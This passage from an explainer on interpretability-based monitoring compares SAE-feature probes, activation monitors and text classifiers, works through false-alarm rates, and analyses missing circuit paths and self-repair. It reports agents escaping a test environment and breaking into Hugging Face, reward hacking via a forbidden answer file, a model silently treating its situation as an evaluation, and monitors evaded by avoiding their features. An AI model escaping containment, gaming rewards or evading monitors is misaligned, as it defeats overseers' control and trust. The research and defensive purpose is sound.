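But an unusual input isn't always a mistake. The alarm would go off for a biography in an odd format and miss a mistake that was already common in the record. The AI safety researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill argues that every type of monitoring is much harder when people don't know what they are looking for. People who have real examples of the problem can train a probe on them or show them to a language-model monitor.

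### Do named features improve detection?

An SAE computes its features from a layer's activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack. They usually contain less, because some of it is left in the SAE's reconstruction error. A monitor built on features can therefore outperform a probe on the raw activations only if the features make the property easier to learn from limited data, or if what the monitor learns carries over better to new data.

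Two studies from 2025, recounted in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026), looked for this advantage and did not find it. One was the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, which covered scarce data, unfamiliar data, and cases where one label was much rarer than the other. In the other, by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, probes built on SAE features were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar data. These results count heavily against SAEs as detectors, because better features ought to help most when data is scarce or inputs are unfamiliar.

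SAE features did better in other comparisons. Mallagundla and Patel cite Gallifant and colleagues, who found that SAE features beat raw activations at safety classification and that the results transferred from a Google model with two billion parameters to one with nine billion. They also cite Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, using SAE probes to find personal data in text. When trained on synthetic examples, these probes carried over to real traffic better than other kinds of probe. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published that comparison.

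How the monitor combines tokens can also affect the result. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that SAE features beat raw activations when the monitor used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text (max-pooling). A feature with a strength of 5 on one token out of 1,000 and zero on the rest has an average of only 0.005 but a maximum of 5. The maximum of a raw activation is probably less informative, because each activation mixes many features. The same study improved ordinary probes considerably by adding a prompt about the task before reading the activations, especially when training data were scarce or the test data were unfamiliar. How well an SAE compares may therefore depend on how much effort went into the baseline probe.

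Mallagundla and Patel's own experiment suggests a different advantage, that monitors using SAE features can be smaller. They trained monitors to label every token in a conversation with one of seven topics, such as law, finance or healthcare. They tested them on two of Google's Gemma-3 models, with one and four billion parameters. They kept 150 of the SAE's 16,384 features from each of the last ten layers, so a monitor received 1,500 numbers per token. Monitors of the same types that received the raw activations of those layers had to be several times larger to perform as well.

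The researchers trained the monitors on 7,000 conversations written by another language model and used another 3,000 for validation and testing. The monitors also worked on text that the Gemma models generated themselves. When the researchers inserted off-topic remarks, removed topics or reordered sections, the monitors' scores fell by at most 5 points on a 100-point accuracy measure.

This result does not show that interpretability helped, because a monitor with fewer inputs can be smaller whether or not a person understands those inputs. The system also has to calculate the 1,500 features, which takes at least one dot product per feature for every token. Mallagundla and Patel note that existing practitioner guidance advises against using an SAE when the target is known in advance. A developer with a specific problem and enough labelled examples should still start with an ordinary probe.

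### Do activations reveal more than the text?

A classifier that uses only the text is a simple alternative to any of these monitors. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) studied 15 open language models. They compared 38 ways of reading harmfulness from activations with text classifiers and the models' own refusals, using reworded versions of harmful and harmless requests.

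One of the monitors was Latent Guard, which stores the average activations for harmful and for harmless prompts at every layer. It compares a new prompt's activations with both averages at each layer and flags the prompt if the harmful averages match better overall. As designed, it uses the activations at the last token of the request. With activations from that position, Latent Guard was worse at ranking prompts by harmfulness than a classifier based on counts of words and word pairs in all 15 models. Linear probes and small neural-network probes did about as well as text classifiers trained on the same examples, so using the model's internal state gave them no advantage.

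Monitors that read the activations just before the model's reply did better. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold so that a monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The monitor then caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. The difference depends on two groups of prompts:

gain = (1 − r) × a − r × (1 − c)

Here r is the share of harmful prompts that the model refused, c is the share of those refused prompts that the monitor flagged, and a is the share of answered harmful prompts that it flagged. With r = 0.32 and a gain of 0.12, a must be at least 0.12/0.68, or about 18%, which is its value if the monitor flagged every harmful prompt the model refused (c = 1).

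Such a monitor is meant to catch harmful requests that the model answers, but part of this gain was an artefact. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for standard phrases, which missed replies that hedged, left out the harmful content or refused in other words. The monitor's score also followed the model's own decision to refuse, so it would tend to be low for a dangerous request that the model was fully willing to answer.

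They checked this by taking prompts that one model refused and another answered. Let p_A be the probability that model A's monitor gives a higher score to a prompt that A refused than to one that A answered, and define p_B in the same way for model B. The measure is

p_A + p_B − 1

If both monitors measure only the request, they give each prompt the same score. B answered every prompt that A refused, so a p_A of 0.7 then means a p_B of 0.3, and the measure is zero. It is positive if each monitor follows its own model's refusals. For comparison, the probability that a model's reply would open with a refusal, a direct reading of its decision, scored 0.45 to 0.49. Monitors that read the end of the request were largely independent of the model's decision, while those that read the position before the reply followed it.

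The independent monitors were no better than text classifiers, and the better detectors had much the same blind spots as the model. Mishra and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Schwarz in which probes ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one on the same topic only 59 to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many probes may respond more to the topic than to what the user wants to do.

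These results concern harmful requests, where the words of the prompt already contain much of the evidence. When a model conceals something, the text contains less evidence for a classifier to use, so activations may be more useful.

### What named features add to an alarm

Named features can be useful even if they do not improve accuracy, because a person who receives an alarm has to decide what to do about it. Consider an invented monitor that adds up feature strengths with fixed weights:

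| Feature | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Request for instructions | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| School chemistry | 2 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Constant | | | −1.5 |
| Total | | | 0.5 |

The total is positive, so the monitor raises an alarm. A reviewer can see that the mention of explosives raised the score and that signs of a school lesson almost offset it, so they might check whether the user is a student. The score of a linear probe on raw activations also splits into exact contributions, but there may be thousands of them, and most mean nothing on their own.

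The names can also expose faults in the training data. If all the harmful examples came from one website, a feature for that site's formatting might get one of the largest weights. The judges in the SHIFT experiment found gender features this way. A probe on raw activations can pick up the same fault, but its weights don't reveal it. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which probes learned to respond to trigger words and then failed on unfamiliar data. Named features might have made that mistake easier to notice.

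*Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring* describes feature-based probes for AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software. The features selected to predict an agent's actions and the risks of those actions included some for passwords, authentication, account access and security management. These are plausible things to watch, and a security team could question any feature that looked out of place. The article recommends adding such probes as a signal alongside existing controls.

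A newer method describes activations in sentences instead of with a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly trained two copies of a language model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention one. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. A classifier applied only to the model's output could easily have missed these cases.

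The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a plausible description may still be wrong. The feature names in the table above may also be wrong. The contributions are exact, but "school chemistry" is someone's interpretation of a feature, and a reviewer who trusts a wrong name may dismiss a real threat. To test directly whether feature names help, researchers could give reviewers the same alarms with and without the names and compare their decisions.

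### How many alarms are real?

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the problem is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 93% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 5.5% of harmless ones, and one session in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 93 of them. It also flags about 5,495 of the 99,900 harmless sessions, so only 1.7% of its alarms are real.

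On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions, 94% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. The general rule is

odds that an alarm is real = odds before the alarm × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

An alarm from this monitor multiplies the odds of a real case by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 93/5.5, or about 17. Even odds become 17 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only about 1 to 59. In the second case, for half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.5% to about 0.09%, and confirming a rate that low takes a large test set.

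A cheaper solution is a second check that examines only the flagged sessions. Suppose it confirms 90% of the harmful ones. The outcome then depends mostly on how many of the harmless ones it also confirms:

| Monitoring | Harmful sessions caught (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 93 | 5,495 | 1.7% |
| Second check confirms 20% of harmless flagged sessions | 84 | 1,099 | 7% |
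| Second check confirms 2% of harmless flagged sessions | 84 | 110 | 43% |

The second check has to examine only 5.6% of all sessions. Even if it uses as much compute per session as the monitored model, it adds about 5.6% to the total compute, whereas checking every session would double it.

Developers should measure the second check's error rate on sessions that the monitor has already flagged. Harmless sessions in that group tend to look harmful, so a check that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary sessions may wrongly confirm a much larger share of these. A second probe on the same features would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, while a language model that reads the whole conversation is more likely to make different ones.

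The first monitor can miss a harmful session when, for instance, the harmful computation takes a path that the monitor does not read. The second check cannot recover the seven harmful sessions that the first monitor missed, so it makes sense to set the first monitor's threshold low. If a lower threshold caught 98% of harmful sessions and flagged 12% of harmless ones, the stricter second check would leave 88 real alarms and about 240 false ones. Whether catching four more harmful sessions is worth 130 more false alarms depends on how bad a miss would be.

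Monitors that judge every token have more chances to be wrong. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000 and its errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm on about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token answers. In practice errors often cluster, which lowers the figure. Mallagundla and Patel describe two remedies from earlier work. One system stops an answer only after flagging enough tokens, and another waits until the end of each sentence to decide.

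### Monitors in use

Several AI companies now use probes on their own models, usually followed by a check that takes more compute. Mallagundla and Patel write that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a probe that takes little compute as its first stage, followed by a larger classifier. The journalist Harry Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. Google has also put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to limit misuse.

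BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system at OpenAI with more layers. Activation probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, and reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in. OpenAI tested the system on recordings of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

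OpenAI knew about that incident when it ran the test, so an alarm during live training is stronger evidence. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Both results are for the whole system, so it is unclear from them how much the probes contributed. The report also gives no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how many alerts people have to review for each real one.

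Monitors can also target reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in training or testing in a way the developers did not intend, such as by reading the answers. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) proposed a monitor that looks for signs of reward hacking while a fine-tuned language model is still writing, because the finished answer may not reveal it. Goodfire claims in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that its probes can detect it efficiently and in real time. Goodfire sells this kind of technology, so its claims need independent testing, preferably at the low rates of cheating that developers would see in practice.

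In November 2026, Goodfire also presented a way to use such signals during training. In an experiment Booth describes, models solved maths puzzles with access to an answer file they had been told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time, so the researchers used a probe to penalise cheating. In early tests, the technique could also discourage medical-image classifiers from relying on misleading clues, so it might be an alternative to editing out spurious features. Goodfire has tried it only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading systems.

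A probe that helps to train a model is no longer an independent check on it. Carefully chosen inputs or further training can also defeat monitors based on internal components. Barez and colleagues recommend combining these monitors with safeguards that check the model's behaviour, so that one safeguard can catch what another misses. They also recommend tracking a monitor's performance on live data, because there is no outward sign when it stops working.

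## What goes wrong when part of the circuit is missing?

A network can reach the same decision along more than one path. If a circuit contains only one of them, editing it may not change the decision, and a monitor that reads it may miss cases where the network uses another path.

### Two paths to the same signal

In the four-person biography classifier, g is 1 if the biography contains female-associated wording. Suppose the network calculates g from two detectors, p for pronouns such as "she" and q for women's first names:

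g = min(1, p + q)

A biography with both has p = q = 1, so g is 1. Setting either p or q to 0 leaves g at 1, and g drops to 0 only when both are removed. A researcher who ablates one component at a time will therefore find neither path. A developer who knows only about p and removes it leaves the bias in place for every woman whose biography gives her first name. A monitor that reads only p misses every biography in which only the first name signals the person's sex.

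Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish this arrangement from two others. In an OR structure, like this one, a single active input is enough. In an AND structure, every input has to be active. In an additive structure, each input contributes its own share. With two inputs, the output changes as follows:

| Structure | Formula | Ablate p while q is active | Ablate both | Activate p while q is inactive |
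|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | min(1, p + q) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| AND | max(0, p + q − 1) | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Additive | p + q | 2 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

Most circuit searches ablate one component while the others stay active. In this method, called noising, researchers run the network on an input that produces the behaviour and replace the component's values with those from an input that does not. In denoising, they run the network on the input without the behaviour and restore one component at a time. As the table shows, noising misses OR paths and denoising misses AND paths. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) credits this rule to Heimersheim and Nanda.

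Attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, doesn't help. When p and q are both 1, a small change in either one alone leaves g at 1, so both gradients are zero and the method discards both paths. A search that deletes connections one by one does slightly better. Once it has deleted p, deleting q would change the output, so it keeps q. The order of the search determines which path it keeps.

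A circuit that leaves out backup components can still be perfectly faithful. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every input of the AND and additive structures, but only one input of each OR structure. A search that rewards both faithfulness and small size therefore favors circuits without the other OR inputs, which are the backups.

To fix this, they run both kinds of search and merge the results. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. They tried this on GPT-2-small with three language tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. At equal size, removing a merged circuit damaged the model's performance more than removing a circuit found by noising alone, though the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful.

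They also tested the labels by removing one or two connections that lead into the same component. Removing one OR connection changed the output little, but this is hardly independent evidence, because a connection gets the OR label only if noising did not find it. The other results are more informative. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, whereas removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. On one task, the OR connections also came almost exclusively from components with the same role, as expected if they back each other up.

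It is less clear how common strong backups are. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for them in four language models. The researchers first found the smallest circuit that distinguished living from non-living things with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They then deleted that circuit and searched again, since a backup is easier to find when it is the only path left. The best circuits from the second search had a faithfulness near zero, so the method found no compact backup. A backup could still exist if it were spread over very many connections or appeared only on other data.

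### Compensation by later layers

In the example, q is active all along, but some components change what they do only after an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks that have backups.

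Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for individual attention heads. They compared the change in the score of the correct next token with the change in the head's direct contribution to that score:

self-repair = change in score − change in direct contribution

Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and sizes, mainly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete, so ablation still lowered the score a little. It also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution, so that ablation improved the prediction.

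Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Before computing the final score, a transformer divides the running total of its activations by a measure of the total's size. Ablating a head usually makes the total smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

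If the original score is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost contribution is 0.5, the score changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. Without rescaling it would change by −0.5, so rescaling alone repairs more than half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

The choice of neutral value matters here too. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens to which one head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. Some apparent redundancy is therefore a side effect of how researchers ablate. In a classifier, rescaling can hide a fall in the score but can't change its sign, because it multiplies the score by a positive number. If the label depends only on that sign, rescaling alone can't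 restore a label that the ablation has flipped.

A second mechanism involves neurons that normally cancel part of what an earlier head has written. When researchers ablate the head, these neurons have less to cancel, so they cancel less, which makes up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found that only a few neurons did this on any one prompt, but the set of neurons varied between prompts. A researcher would therefore have trouble listing all the compensating neurons to include in a circuit.

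Self-repair makes a small drop in performance hard to interpret. When Bouger and colleagues removed six heads from a filter for malicious prompts, performance dropped slightly. Other heads may have compensated, or the six may have mattered less than they seemed to. Measuring the remaining components' direct contributions before and after the removal would help to distinguish these explanations. Because repair is usually incomplete, changes in the score can also reveal effects too small to change the label.

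### Effects that do not add up

The OR structure is a special case of a more general problem: the effect of one component can depend on what the others are doing. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this dependence by comparing noising with denoising. Let Y(x, z) be the output when the network runs on input x but one component has its value from input z. With a clean input c, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted input k, which does not, the definitions are

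removal effect = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k)

restoration effect = Y(k, c) − Y(k, k)

interaction = removal effect − restoration effect

The paper calls the removal effect the natural indirect effect and the restoration effect the pure indirect effect. In the OR structure, p has a removal effect of 0, a restoration effect of 1 and an interaction of −1. In the AND structure, these values are 1, 0 and +1. In the additive structure, the removal and restoration effects are equal and the interaction is 0.

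Researchers often treat the removal effect as the component's own contribution, but it also includes the interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if everything after the component is a weighted sum plus a constant. Otherwise, the interaction can grow as the component and the rest of the network change more between the two inputs, and as the later computation curves more sharply.

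Their measurements fit this. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2-small by the effect of removing each one, and again by the effect of restoring it. On subject-verb agreement, where the two inputs differ in one word, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. This is mildly reassuring about the circuits that Marks and colleagues found for the same task, although those consisted of SAE features in another model. On a task with less similar inputs, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2-medium it was only 0.15.

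The indirect object identification task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2-small, including "name movers", which copy the correct name to the output. They found the backups for the name movers only by ablating whole groups of heads at once.

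One name mover has the largest restoration effect in the model (2.58) but ranks only twelfth by removal effect (0.29). Four backup heads rank between 4th and 12th by restoration effect but between 15th and 128th by removal effect. Ranking by restoration effect fails for the heads that detect the repeated name "John". They have almost no effect when researchers restore them alone, because the heads that use their output still receive corrupted input. Both rankings therefore leave out heads that the model needs.

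Using very similar inputs would shrink the interactions, but it also hides components. When the researchers only swapped the two names, both sentences still contained a repeated name, and all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repetition, dropped out of the top 26.

Interactions also arise between components that researchers ablate together:

effect of removing A and B = effect of removing A + effect of removing B + cross-interaction

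For the two paths in the OR structure, this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. A larger group has another term for every subset of two or more components, which for 26 heads makes more than 67 million. Individual effects therefore need not predict what happens when someone removes a whole circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show this by ablating different groups of heads and measuring how far the model's preference for the correct name falls:

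| Heads ablated | Fall in preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing every head does less damage than removing only the circuit. The heads outside the circuit help when it is present, but without it they push the model towards the wrong name. One backup head also reverses its effect, lowering the preference for the correct name by 0.36 in the intact model and raising it by 0.24 once the name movers are removed.

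The table also gives the circuit's faithfulness and the result of the complement test. Measured from the level with all heads ablated, these are (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68 = 0.61 and (3.68 − 4.75)/3.68 = −0.29. If the effects of the circuit and the rest of the network added up, the two results would sum to 1. A circuit containing only p scores 1 on both in the OR example, for a sum of 2, and 0 on both in the AND example. A sum far from 1, such as the 0.32 here, is therefore an easily computed sign that the circuit and the rest of the network interact. A sum near 1 is less informative, since opposite interactions can cancel in an average.

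Components can also appear necessary when they are not. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example built from XOR operations, which output 1 only if their two inputs differ. If both inputs are 1, the output is 0. Removing one input changes the output to 1, but removing both leaves it at 0. Someone testing one component at a time would therefore keep both, although the network works with both removed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that merging noising and denoising does not identify XOR structures.

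Ablating a whole set of components together avoids part of the problem, because it measures the effect of removing that set, including interactions. Individual effects can suggest candidates for the set, and the joint test can check them. But the joint test can't find a better set, and there are many possible sets to search. GPT-2-small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and almost half a million groups of three, and a model with thousands of features has far more of both.

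Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend using interactions to decide where to look. Measuring an interaction for one component and one pair of inputs takes only four runs of the network. But a negative value isn't enough to identify which other component is the backup. Three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. The usual test models aren't much help either. In 99 of 129 small transformers built from known programs, interactions were practically zero for every component tested, so a search method can do well on those models without being able to handle redundancy.

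### An active remainder

A decomposition that assigns every weight to some part can still hide a backup, because the backup's weights may be left in the remainder. Suppose a targeted decomposition extracts p from biographies that contain both pronouns and names, and leaves the redundant q in the remainder. The adversarial ablations do not expose the omission, because as long as p is on, the output is 1 whether q is on or off.

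Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, can make two mechanisms that feed it act like an OR structure, even if each simply adds to a score. This happens because once the scores make one answer almost certain, further evidence for it hardly changes the output.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's test for hidden duplicates would detect q, because ablating p leaves g at 1 in the full model but lowers it to 0 in the extracted circuit. They flagged a piece if ablating it increased the divergence from the original output by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the extracted circuit, averaged over the inputs on which the piece was active.

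Both limits are necessary. If ablating a piece has little effect even in the extracted circuit, there is little for a backup to compensate for. If ablating it has a large effect in the full model, the model's behaviour may have changed so much that the two divergences are no longer comparable. Because of this second limit, the test can detect only backups that compensate almost completely. If q had a strength of 0.5, ablating p would lower g from 1 to 0.5 in the full model. The test would not flag p, even though q would preserve half of the signal.

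The test correctly flagged many of the attention components in the researchers' toy network, which had two copying mechanisms. The network had to learn the task twice because the researchers randomly dropped each attention layer's contribution 40% of the time during training, always keeping at least one layer's contribution.

It also flagged some pieces in the CSS decomposition, which is preliminary evidence that the catch-all contains working duplicates. A developer who deleted the extracted pieces to remove an ability could leave those duplicates in place.

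The test found no such signs in the numpy and pandas decomposition of the 12-layer model. This result is weak evidence on its own, because many ablations did more damage in the full model than in the extracted circuit, which makes the comparison unreliable. But the editing experiment on the same model supports it. Removing the pieces specific to one line eliminated the model's ability to complete that line while the catch-all was still running, and a complete duplicate in the catch-all would have preserved that ability.

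The contrast makes sense, since two short memorised lines probably involve fewer mechanisms than a whole computer language.

### What "no harmful circuit was found" covers

Missing parts are especially misleading when researchers report that they found nothing. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that analyses 30% of a model's computation, finds no circuit for deception and concludes that the model is safe, even though such a circuit could be in the other 70%.

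A simple calculation shows how little such a search may establish. Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model contains a harmful circuit, which could be anywhere with equal probability, and that the search detects any such circuit in the part it covers. Then

chance after finding nothing = π(1 − c)/(1 − πc)

where π is the initial chance and c is the share covered. If the search covers 30% of the computation, the chance falls from 10% to 7.2%. If it covers 90%, the chance falls to 1.1%. These assumptions are generous. A search by single ablations may detect no fully redundant circuits at all, wherever it looks, and for those the chance would stay at 10%. Nobody yet has a good way to measure c, either. The number of components examined is a poor substitute, because a few unexamined ones may do most of the work.

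Choosing components by their descriptions can also miss part of the circuit. Barez and colleagues give the example of a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour. If none of these features contributes to deception, the team may conclude that the model is honest, even if features with harmless descriptions are producing deception.

They draw three distinctions that explain how a convincing analysis can give false assurance:

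- Reconstructing activations is different from reconstructing the computation. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce a layer's activations accurately by a different calculation from the model's own.
- A sufficient circuit may be incomplete. It can reproduce the behaviour on the test examples while omitting backup paths or the mechanisms that handle unusual cases.
- A plausible feature may have no causal role. A feature can respond consistently to one recognisable property although no later step uses it.

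Each of these problems needs a different check. To test reconstructed activations, researchers can make the same changes to the original and the reconstruction and compare the results. Running the complement test on varied inputs can reveal missing paths, and ablation can show whether a feature affects the output. Passing one check does not compensate for failing another. For example, a feature may strongly affect the output and still belong to only one of several paths.

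The first distinction matters most when researchers study a substitute for the original network, such as one with transcoders in place of its MLPs. If every training biography with a female pronoun also gives a woman's first name, and vice versa, a substitute that computes g = p will match the original min(1, p + q) perfectly on those biographies. Researchers who examined the substitute would correctly find that it does not use first names, but they would be wrong to conclude the same about the original.

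Barez and colleagues suggest testing substitutes with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. Researchers would make matching changes in the original and the substitute and check whether their outputs change in the same way. In the example, copying p = 0 from a man's biography into a woman's leaves g at 1 in the original but lowers it to 0 in the substitute.

However, such a test covers only values that occur in the chosen inputs. Suppose the substitute computes max(p, q). It matches the original for every combination of zeros and ones, so no swap between ordinary biographies will distinguish them. But if a developer halves both detectors, g falls to 0.5 in the substitute and stays at 1 in the original. Anyone who plans an edit on a substitute therefore needs to test it on the original model.

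Even careful work on small networks has missed parts of a mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which one team explained how networks learn certain algebraic operations, a second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third found gaps in both. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much they examined and with which tools. For example, the evidence might support the claim that there was no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, but not the broader claim that no deception circuit exists.

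### When is an incomplete circuit good enough?

Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. Whether that is enough depends on which part is missing and what the circuit is for. Suppose the biography classifier detects female-associated wording in 100 biographies. Sixty of them contain both pronouns and a woman's first name, 25 contain only pronouns and 15 contain only a name. Developers who know about p but not q would get very different results from reading p and from removing it:

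| Action | Biographies affected |
|---|---|
| Raise an alarm when p is active | 85 of 100 |
| Remove p | 25 of 100 lose the gender signal |
| Remove p and q | 100 of 100 lose the gender signal |

Backups make p a poor target for an edit, but a monitor that reads p still works as long as p is active too. In an AND structure, where a behaviour needs both p and q, a developer can stop the behaviour by removing either one, without knowing the rest of the circuit. A monitor that reads only p would catch every case, but it would also raise false alarms whenever p is active without q.

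An incomplete circuit is therefore good enough for monitoring if it is active in most of the cases that matter and inactive in most of the others. Developers can measure both rates on labelled examples without explaining the whole decision. They should include examples that the model processes through unusual routes, since the monitor on p would appear to miss nothing on a test set of biographies with both pronouns and names. Barez and colleagues think partial understanding combined with strong behavioural safeguards may already be enough for general AI services, but not for high-stakes uses.

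A monitor that misses 15% of cases in ordinary use can miss nearly all of an attacker's prompts if the attacker learns which features the monitor reads and avoids activating them. The miss rate on ordinary data is therefore not a sufficient test for a monitor that has to withstand deliberate evasion.

An intervention needs a circuit that contains at least one necessary step on every path developers want to block. The circuit does not have to be faithful, so even the 86-node verb circuit could be useful for an edit. The decomposition does not have to be complete either, since SHIFT worked although its SAEs left some of the activations unexplained. Developers can check whether an edit is good enough by testing it in the complete network on inputs that use each suspected path separately.

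How much of the behaviour can acceptably remain depends on the purpose of the intervention. A profession classifier that still relies slightly on gender may be much better than the original. But when developers try to erase dangerous knowledge from a language model, a user who finds even one remaining path to that knowledge can still get the answer.

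## Would another analysis, or other data, give the same components?

More than one analysis can fit a classifier well. A second team using another search method or another sample of data may find different components that pass the same tests. Very small networks are best for studying how this happens, because researchers can list and test every possible circuit in them.

### One small network, several explanations

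The four-person biography classifier makes a mistake exactly when medical vocabulary m and female-associated wording g differ. A network with two neurons, u and v, can detect those mistakes:

u = ReLU(m + g)

v = ReLU(m + g − 1)

score = u − 2v

It raises an alarm if the score is positive. The male nurse and the female professor have u = 1 and v = 0, for a score of 1. The female nurse has u = 2 and v = 1, and the male professor has 0 for both, so each of them scores 0. Here are four explanations of what the network does, with the results of testing them:

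| Explanation | Fits the four people? | Still right if v is set to 0? | Still right if u is set to 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and v both mean "both properties are present" | No | – | – |
| u counts the properties, and the alarm sounds if the count is one; v has no role | Yes | No | Yes |
| u means "at least one", v means "both", and the alarm sounds if u and v differ | Yes | Yes | No |
| u means "at least one", v means "both", and the alarm sounds if u is true and v is false | Yes | Yes | Yes |

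Observation eliminates only the first explanation, which gives the male nurse and the male professor the same values although the network treats them differently. Setting v to 0 makes the network raise an alarm for the female nurse too, so v does have a role. Setting u to 0 stops all alarms, whereas under the third explanation the network would raise one for the female nurse. The third explanation fits all ordinary inputs because v is never true in them unless u is also true.

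The last explanation passes every test, but so does another, in which u counts the properties and the alarm sounds if the count is more than twice v. The two explanations predict different scores if someone copies u from the female nurse into the run on the male nurse. The score rises from 1 to 2, as the counting explanation predicts, but the network raises an alarm either way, so anyone who cares only about the alarm has no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

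In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively tested the circuits in networks they had trained. The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to describe every neuron as a logic gate. A neuron's values often fit several gates. Suppose a neuron has the value 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 or 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if "true" means any value above 0.2, and an AND gate if it means any value above 0.8. The circuits had about 536 consistent descriptions on average, and more than 45,000 in total.

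The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One calculates "A or B" and "not both A and B", then checks that both results are true. The other calculates "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks that either result is true. The researchers looked for neurons that could represent these intermediate steps, and tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network and comparing the outputs. 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so even interventions could not settle which steps this network takes.

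Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number, so networks with less spare capacity may allow fewer explanations.

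These counts treat two circuits as different even if they differ by a single connection, so they are better evidence that the tests are permissive than that a network has thousands of distinct mechanisms. The ambiguity also occurs beyond logic functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

### Repeating the search in language models

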